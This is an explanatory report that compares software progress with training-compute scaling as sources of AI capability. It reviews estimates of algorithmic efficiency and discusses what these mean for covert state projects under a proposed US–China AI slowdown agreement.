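# Software progress and training-compute scaling as sources of AI capability, and the spread of software to covert projects

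## The two sources of capability gain and the problem of secret projects

Developers make AI systems more capable mainly through compute scaling, which means using more computing power for training, and software progress, which means finding methods that produce a better system with the same computing power. The distinction matters to governments that want to slow AI down by agreement. Inspectors can count the chips that provide computing power, but software is knowledge, and a state that signs the agreement and secretly continues development may pick up a good deal of it without building anything.

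### Training, chips and H100-equivalents

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, likens to knobs. To train the model, a program shows it a piece of data, such as a passage with the next word hidden, compares its guess with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages use other material, such as tasks with a grader that rewards success. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI 2027, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in 2025, explains a FLOP as a single addition or multiplication.

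Most of these operations can run in parallel, and AI chips are processors built for that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the growth of AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, according to Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, and Dean assumes 40% of it. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer who wants a larger total can buy more chips, buy faster ones or run them for longer.

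Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. H100e measure the computing capacity of a stock of chips, while FLOP measure the amount of computation the chips have done.

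The conversion is based on the chips' specifications on paper. It also suits training better than running a finished model, where memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead when he estimates how many copies of a model a company could run. H100e are good enough for counting chips under an agreement, but they give only a first approximation of what somebody could do with a particular hidden stock.

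Developers use their chips to train models, run them, and do experiments. Running a model, called inference, answers users' requests or sets the model to work inside the company. The experiments, which are less visible, involve training many smaller or shorter-lived models to find out which ideas work before committing to an expensive run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that over the year it divided its compute roughly evenly between inference on one side and research and training on the other. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

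The training compute of a well-known model is therefore a poor guide to how many chips its developer needed to develop it. A secret project also needs computing capacity for experiments and for running its models, in addition to the main training run. It can avoid the experiments only if someone else has already done them and the results are available.

### Software progress and effective compute

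Software progress is defined in terms of compute. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model several times with increasing amounts of compute and plots capability against compute, producing a rising curve. The developer then makes a change, such as filtering out bad training data, and plots the curve again. If the change helps, the new curve lies to the left of the old one because the model reaches each level of capability with less compute. The size of that shift is the gain in software efficiency. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) describes software progress this way, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute budget that a given level of performance requires.

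Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress", which is a little misleading because it includes better data and training techniques as well as new algorithms and architectures. The best-known example of a new architecture is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced older networks that read text one word at a time. Epoch AI suspects in its essay that data accounts for most of the gain. Here, "software progress" means all of these improvements, and "algorithmic progress" means only new algorithms and architectures, except where a source uses the term more broadly.

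Putting the two sources together gives effective compute:

E = S × C

Effective compute, E, is the amount of compute a developer would have needed in a base year to get the same result. It equals training compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency relative to that year, S. If a developer triples its training compute and its methods become four times as efficient, effective compute rises 12-fold. The same increase could have come from 12 times as many chips with the old methods, or from better methods alone on the old chips. People in the field often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the two sources then add. Tripling is about 0.5 OOMs and quadrupling about 0.6, for a total of about 1.1.

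Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. It attributed a factor of 300,000 to growth in training compute and the remaining factor of 25 to efficiency. Although the compute factor was much larger, Hernandez and Brown considered their efficiency estimate conservative and said they didn't know which source had contributed more. Later estimates put software progress at several times a year, with very wide error bars.

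The formula is useful but leaves a lot out. For one thing, S has no value until somebody chooses what to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". Test loss is a model's prediction error on text that was not in its training data. With a different test, the 4 may become a 3 or a 10.

A more serious problem is that S can depend on C. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of a scale-dependent algorithm that cuts training compute by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for a very large one. Multiplying such a gain into a single S for all developers gives the wrong answer for those with few chips.

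*GATE* adds that software progress may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it advances the frontier. This matters little to an ordinary company, but it could be most of what matters to a secret project, which may only need to reproduce what the leaders could do two years ago.

### What a covert project receives

A covert project is a secret effort, usually by a state, to develop AI beyond what an agreement allows. Any agreement between the United States and China has to account for the possibility of one, because neither government would trust the other to comply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the deal must leave each side better off even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

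Chips make this look feasible. Few companies design them, few factories produce them, most of them sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave the remaining 1.5% for covert projects.

A covert project in China might have roughly the hardware that a leading laboratory had a few years earlier, and would be competing with legitimate developers who have far more. Dean forecast in April 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China. If China held 10 million H100e and hid 1.5% of them, its covert project would have 150,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023. All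 these figures are uncertain, and a state could divert more than inspectors expect.

Such a project's capabilities depend on its software, so the two sources of progress affect it differently. Suppose legitimate developers have 100 units of compute and a covert project has one, and both start with a software efficiency of 1. The legitimate developers want 12 times as much effective compute. Suppose also that leakage is complete, meaning that everything they learn about software reaches the covert project.

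| How legitimate developers gain their factor of 12 | Their effective compute | Covert project's effective compute | Their lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only (12 × 1) | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 times |
| Both (3 × 4) | 1,200 | 4 | 300 times |
| Software only (1 × 12) | 1,200 | 12 | 100 times |

The legitimate developers end up at the same level in every row, but the covert project improves only when the gain comes from software. It then gains the full factor of 12 without adding a chip or running an experiment.

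Even in the last row, the legitimate developers keep the lead they started with, but part of the worry is about absolute levels of capability, not just which side has the better AI. If a dangerous capability takes an effective compute of T, a project needs T/S units of actual compute to reach it, and every improvement in S lowers that number for everybody who has the software. At some point the number falls below the amount of compute a state can hide. With further improvement, it falls below what a university owns, and Astral Codex Ten argues that by then trustless deals have become impossible, because anyone could be concealing a few scattered supercomputers.

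The table makes the case for compute look stronger than it is, though. It assumes that leakage is complete, although some methods are hard to copy and a government could try to keep others secret. It gives both sides the same S, although scale-dependent algorithms would do less for the project with one unit of compute. It leaves out any software the covert project develops itself. It also covers only the period when the agreement holds. In the first row, the legitimate developers end up with twelve times the chips they started with, and those chips would be available for any use if the agreement collapsed.

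The net effect of these corrections is uncertain. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially unsure of its estimates.

### Plan A and the choice it poses

The distinction between the sources of AI progress was long an academic matter, since no government was proposing to choose between them. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, made it a practical choice. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research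 transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal, in which both countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that AI companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the weights are the trained parameters). AI would keep improving at a supervised pace, mainly through compute, while the governments held software back, partly because software leaks.

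*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to the plan, proposes reversing its central choice by banning new chips and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through software. The essay accepts that software is more likely than hardware to reach covert projects, but objects that Plan A would leave a huge stock of chips available if the deal broke down. A stricter option is to restrict both, so that covert projects gain neither new hardware nor new ideas. This would forgo the benefits of better AI for as long as the restriction lasted, and the agreement would have to hold throughout that time.

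Whether an agreed slowdown should still allow progress from compute, from software, or from neither is largely an empirical question. If software contributes little to progress, or if most of it works only for those with huge numbers of chips, a covert project gains little from leaks and the case for restricting software is weaker. If software contributes a great deal and spreads easily to covert projects, 150,000 hidden chips are a much larger problem in 2035 than they are today.

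## How much of AI progress comes from software

Most estimates of software progress fall between 3 and 10 times a year, so matching last year's capabilities takes between a third and a tenth of last year's compute. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If these figures are right, software accounts for between two-fifths and three-fifths of the growth in effective compute. Individual estimates vary far more widely, though, and some measure different things under the same name.

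Researchers could measure software efficiency directly by training a model with 2020 methods on 2026 compute and comparing it with a current model. That would spend a frontier training budget on obsolete methods, so they infer efficiency from existing models instead. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, but developers often keep training compute secret.

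### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a standard one:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the test loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Raising N or D lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

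This formula doesn't account for better methods, so they replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow by a fixed percentage every year, even if the real model and dataset stay the same size. Suppose a model from 2016 and a model from 2022 have the same N and D, but the newer one has a lower loss. The extended formula attributes the difference to six years of better methods. Fitting this formula to the data gives the growth rates that best account for all such differences at once. Adding the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data gives the growth rate of effective compute.

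"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted its formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on two old collections of English text. It found that effective compute from better methods doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The central estimate is fairly robust to the choice of formula, but the uncertainty around it is not. Pooling the ten best of about 90 variants gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or growth of 1.6 to 256 times a year.

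This became the standard figure for software progress, but it is now mostly of historical interest. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what developers have improved since then is in later stages of training.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Predicting text from Wikipedia and old newspapers is also quite different from what people want models to do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, come closer, but the best models often reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to fit a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark. A model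 whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Because many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that had none in common. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

The next step was to separate compute from software:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Meta's Llama models meet this requirement because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. Three generations, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, every other model's capability and compute determine its b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute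 needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimated rate of software progress depends almost entirely on k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. The first two Llama generations imply software progress of about 5× and 4× per year. The third implies about 20×, because its k is lower and software therefore has to account for more of the improvement over time. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their overall range runs from 1× to 50× per year. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7× per year. This estimate is also biased, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute.

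*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied similar reasoning to a different measure of capability. This was the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much the horizon grows with compute within model families, worked out how much effective compute the actual growth in horizons required, and subtracted the growth in real compute. The remaining growth was about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. This includes some later-stage training, which the 2024 estimate left out. But the relation between compute and capability again came from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

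### Following the cheapest model

A simpler method doesn't require a formula relating compute to capability. The researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less compute than any before it. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score is falling.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. He used models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more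 weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

This estimate is fragile, as the results for individual score levels show. The compute required to reach a score of 50 fell by a factor of 2 a year, while the compute required to reach 45 fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute, was the first model in the data to reach 45. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with much less compute. On the fitted line, this difference in compute appears as a week of progress, but it arose because the two companies had been using methods of different efficiency all along. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other very large model, the weighted average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

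The estimated contribution of software also depends on the level of performance chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains using older work on image recognition. Better methods seem to have contributed little at an easy level, which early models could reach with modestly more compute, but nearly everything at a hard level, where those models might have needed an astronomical amount.

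Ho and colleagues had also tried the cheapest-model method, but they considered its results unreliable and put them in an appendix. Those results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of 10. Scher objected that Ho and colleagues' preferred method rested on just 12 Llama models. He has a point, and neither approach has nearly enough data. His considered estimate is lower than his headline figure, at about 20 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable in the comments on the post still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which isn't far from Scher's 20.

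Scher worked out a comparison by hand that makes rates of this size more believable. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold over a year.

### Catch-up and frontier rates

The estimates of 3 to 6 and those of 16 to 60 differ largely because they measure different things. Scher calls his estimate a catch-up rate, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an *existing* capability falls. The frontier rate is how much improved methods add to what the leading developers can achieve with the compute they have. The catch-up rate matters most for a covert project.

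Catch-up is likely to be faster than frontier progress for several reasons. The most important is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may need a fraction of the compute, but only because someone has already trained the large one, and the estimates don't count the compute used for that. Distillation greatly raises the catch-up rate but hardly affects the frontier rate. Suppose the largest model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train. Distillation might reproduce most of its abilities with 10^24 FLOP, but it couldn't surpass them with 10^25, because there is no better model to learn from.

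Followers also know that the goal is attainable, and often roughly how the leader reached it. The first model to reach a given level of capability may also have used more compute than necessary, as Grok 3 seems to have done, which makes it easy for the next developer to use less. On the other side, Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a given improvement in methods there is equivalent to a large increase in compute. He doubts that returns diminish so sharply on practical tasks.

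*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the distinction. It separates the improvements that all developers share from those particular to one company. The shared improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 in total over the period studied, and advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Efficiency differed between developers by a factor of up to 61, which is a problem for any method that assumes one level of software for the whole industry.

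In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best scores that models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated this ceiling from the earlier ones and checked whether it still fitted the later ones. It did on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the ceiling kept rising. The stable ceilings are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year on every task. They may reflect the benchmarks as much as the models, since a ceiling close to the maximum score can't rise much, but the results do suggest that software progress varies greatly from task to task.

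The prices companies charge for using their models provide another check. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that this overstates software progress because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and part from changes in pricing. Developers also train small models with extra compute to make them cheaper to run, so part of the saving comes from using more compute in training. For models that anyone can download, whose prices depend less on a company's margins, the paper adopts an estimate that prices fall 3.2 times a year after adjusting for hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Scher accepts that falling prices point to a lower rate of software progress than he estimates.

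A frontier rate of 3 to 10 times a year therefore seems reasonable. The evidence suggests a higher rate for catch-up, perhaps 10 to 20 times a year, with 60 the highest the data can support.

### The software share of progress

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The growth came from better chips, more spending on them and longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs have little room left to lengthen, because those of more than about nine months make little economic sense and the trend reaches that length around 2027.

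Growth in compute and growth in software efficiency add when measured in orders of magnitude. Fivefold annual growth in compute is 0.70 orders of magnitude, and threefold annual growth in software efficiency is 0.48. The total is 1.18 orders of magnitude, or 15-fold growth, and software's share is 41% (0.48/1.18). The table repeats this calculation for the other estimates. Its last column uses a slower rate of compute growth, explained below the table.

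| Software progress a year | Where the rate comes from | In orders of magnitude | Software share if compute grows 5× a year | Software share if compute grows 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 0.48 | 41% | 70% |
| 6× | Benchmarks on one scale | 0.78 | 53% | 79% |
| 10× | Best guess of Anson Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.00 | 59% | 83% |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 1.20 | 63% | 86% |
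| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.78 | 72% | 90% |

When the estimated rate of software progress rises 20-fold, from 3 to 60, the software share in the fourth column less than doubles. The share is therefore less uncertain than the rate, at least for a given rate of compute growth. The last two rows combine a catch-up rate for software with a frontier rate for compute, so they describe no actual developer and serve as an upper limit.

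Software's share of progress depends just as much on the rate of compute growth. Epoch AI's figure of 5 times a year describes the models trained with the most compute, which aren't always the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year. If the best models used so little extra compute in their final training runs, software accounted for most of their improvement during those years, even at the lowest rate in the table.

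Other sources give similar figures for the longer trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly growth of 5 times for compute and 2 to 6 times for algorithmic efficiency, which makes the software share 30% to 53%. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute has grown about 4 times a year over the past decade, with computing power per dollar growing 1.5 times a year and spending 2.5 times. With software included, its conservative estimate is that effective compute grows 10 times a year.

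Software's share of the orders of magnitude can differ from its share of the improvement in models. Ho and colleagues (2024) extrapolate that between 2014 and 2023 better methods were worth 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold, which makes the software share 42% in logarithms. They also estimated how much each factor reduced the models' prediction error, using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have arrived. On this measure, better methods contributed 5 to 40% of the improvement. For the step from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they account for 19%, and larger models and datasets account for 81%. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years, and the study warns that no pair of models in its data shows a saving close to that.

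### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took more compute to train than the one before. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its highest setting scores 2.65. With their average k, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to close that gap. OpenAI closed it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, so by the usual definition software efficiency rose at least 28-fold in half a year, which would be almost 800-fold over a full year. Nobody believes software progresses that fast, because the compute of a final training run leaves out other sources of improvement.

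The main change was in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as everything after it. Around September 2024, developers began training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that using compute for this kind of post-training improved performance a lot. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark.

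A gain like this happens only once, because expanding post-training took little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that developers could keep expanding post-training at the same rate for little more than a year. After that, tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, a return to the older pattern.

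Data also mattered, because reasoning training needs many well-designed problems with reliable ways of grading the answers, and these take time to create. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably applied this training to a smaller model instead of GPT-4.5 because it was short of such data, time and compute for experiments. Training compute doesn't include the work that goes into the data. It also excludes the compute of any larger model that generates training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether that should be counted.

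GPT-5 at its highest setting also reasons for a long time before it replies, while GPT-4.5 replies at once. Comparing their scores therefore credits training efficiency with some of the gains from extra computation at inference. Scher noticed the same problem with the two Qwen models. The newer one was ten times cheaper to train but more expensive to use, because its developer had shifted some of the cost from training to use by having it write much longer answers.

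Finally, the compute of the final run excludes experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final run, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute once experiments are included.

### Thin data, strong assumptions and the role of data quality

Anson Ho, the first author of two of these estimates, is probably their harshest critic. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The error bars across the studies run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Too few models have both a trustworthy compute estimate and scores on a benchmark that stayed useful for long. There is also so little public information about post-training compute that no study captures its contribution properly. Developers may also tune their models to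 the popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho suspects this matters somewhat, but not hugely, because models also improve at things outside the tests.

The statistical assumptions may be a bigger problem. Ho's 2024 formula makes software quality depend only on the date, as though every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, first author on the time-horizon estimate, argued that this could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

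Ho still believes that software progress is fast, partly because different methods keep giving rates of several times a year and partly because of individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 in 2020 but does far better on a standard exam covering many academic subjects. From this, Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess for all of training, including the later stages, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If compute grows fivefold a year, that interval puts software's share of progress between 30% and 71%. In policy writing, *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a similar range of 3 to 60 times a year.

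Even if the rate of 10 times a year is right, it may not describe what the term "software progress" suggests. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million. Yet their designs are broadly similar, and it's hard to see how DeepSeek-V3's refinements could account for a difference that large.

Ho thinks that most of the difference comes from data, following an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers trained GPT-2's generation of models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now remove bad material, adjust the proportions of what remains, and add text written by other models to teach particular skills. They spend heavily on this work. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Distillation shows how large the effect of data can be. DistilBERT, an early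 example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute and no new theory of learning. As with any distilled model, that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original.

If Ho is right, much of what papers report as algorithmic progress is the accumulation of better training data, some of it produced by large models. That would change what a developer has to keep secret and what an outsider has to obtain. He isn't certain that data explains everything, because studies that try to exclude distilled models also find rapid progress. His other explanation is algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Nearly all the estimates rule these out by assumption, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists this as a weakness of the current data.

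## How far software progress itself depends on compute

Researchers need compute to find and test new methods, and some of the most valuable methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs. A limit on compute would therefore slow software progress, but the evidence suggests that progress would continue. The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems will take over AI research, because software might then improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

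### Methods that pay off only at scale

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, but their estimate doesn't show which methods produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small transformer, swapped one component at a time for a different version, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which sets how far each parameter shifts after an error, and the part of the model that represents word order. Most swaps changed the compute requirement by less than a factor of 2.

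The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the networks that preceded the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separately measured savings gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. That brought the total to a factor of 76, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

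Their explanation is that how much compute some of the methods save depends on scale. To test this, they trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: modern transformers, transformers with early versions of the main components, and LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. The old and new transformers improved at almost the same rate as compute grew, so the newer components save a roughly constant fraction of compute. LSTMs improved more slowly. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

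This pattern follows from how loss falls with compute. Above a minimum that no model can get below, loss falls as a power of training compute. Suppose that this excess loss is proportional to C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the transformer. Setting the two equal gives the factor by which the transformer saves compute:

saving = k × C^(1 − p/q)

C is the compute the LSTM would need, and k is a constant. If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If the transformer's loss falls faster, q is larger than p and the saving grows with scale. For example, if p is three-quarters of q, every 10,000-fold increase in C makes the saving ten times larger.

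Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla training | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Chinchilla training is a better way to divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla study, published by DeepMind in 2022, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The older rule wasted almost no compute in small runs, but it wasted more and more as runs grew.

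The innovations' combined 3,360-fold saving is still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements might account for the difference, or the extrapolation might be slightly off. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations would have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

If this is right, earlier studies attributed to the passage of time some efficiency gains that came from growth in compute. Training compute grew every year, so a saving that depends on compute rises steadily over time even if nobody discovers anything. The measured rate of software progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. The software efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a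 constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

The general finding is more certain than the exact shares. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated from a fitted line over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. But they didn't test the effect of data, which may be the main source of software progress, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models.

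Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier sorted well-known methods into compute-dependent advances, which mainly help at high compute, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Using published results, they estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The estimated savings from compute-independent methods were smaller. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, each cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

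Their own experiments support this classification only weakly. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model markedly less efficient and the larger one only slightly less, which fits the theory, although neither method beat the baseline at either size. The methods classed as compute-independent fit it less well. Three of them together improved efficiency by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger, so the gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend in either direction, and the experiments didn't test mixture of experts.

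### Software progress at a fixed scale

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, draws a stronger conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues' work. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he argues that the transformer, properly tuned, was a major advance and that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He describes a hypothetical case in which developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale by 2025, the usual method of measurement would show a tenfold gain in software over that period, even though the software had not changed.

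Byrnes also doubts some of the gains that companies attribute to software. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed and then buys more. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the rate drops to 40% until engineers restore it. The company might call that recovery a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same improvement twice. Such work matters a great deal, but its gains are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

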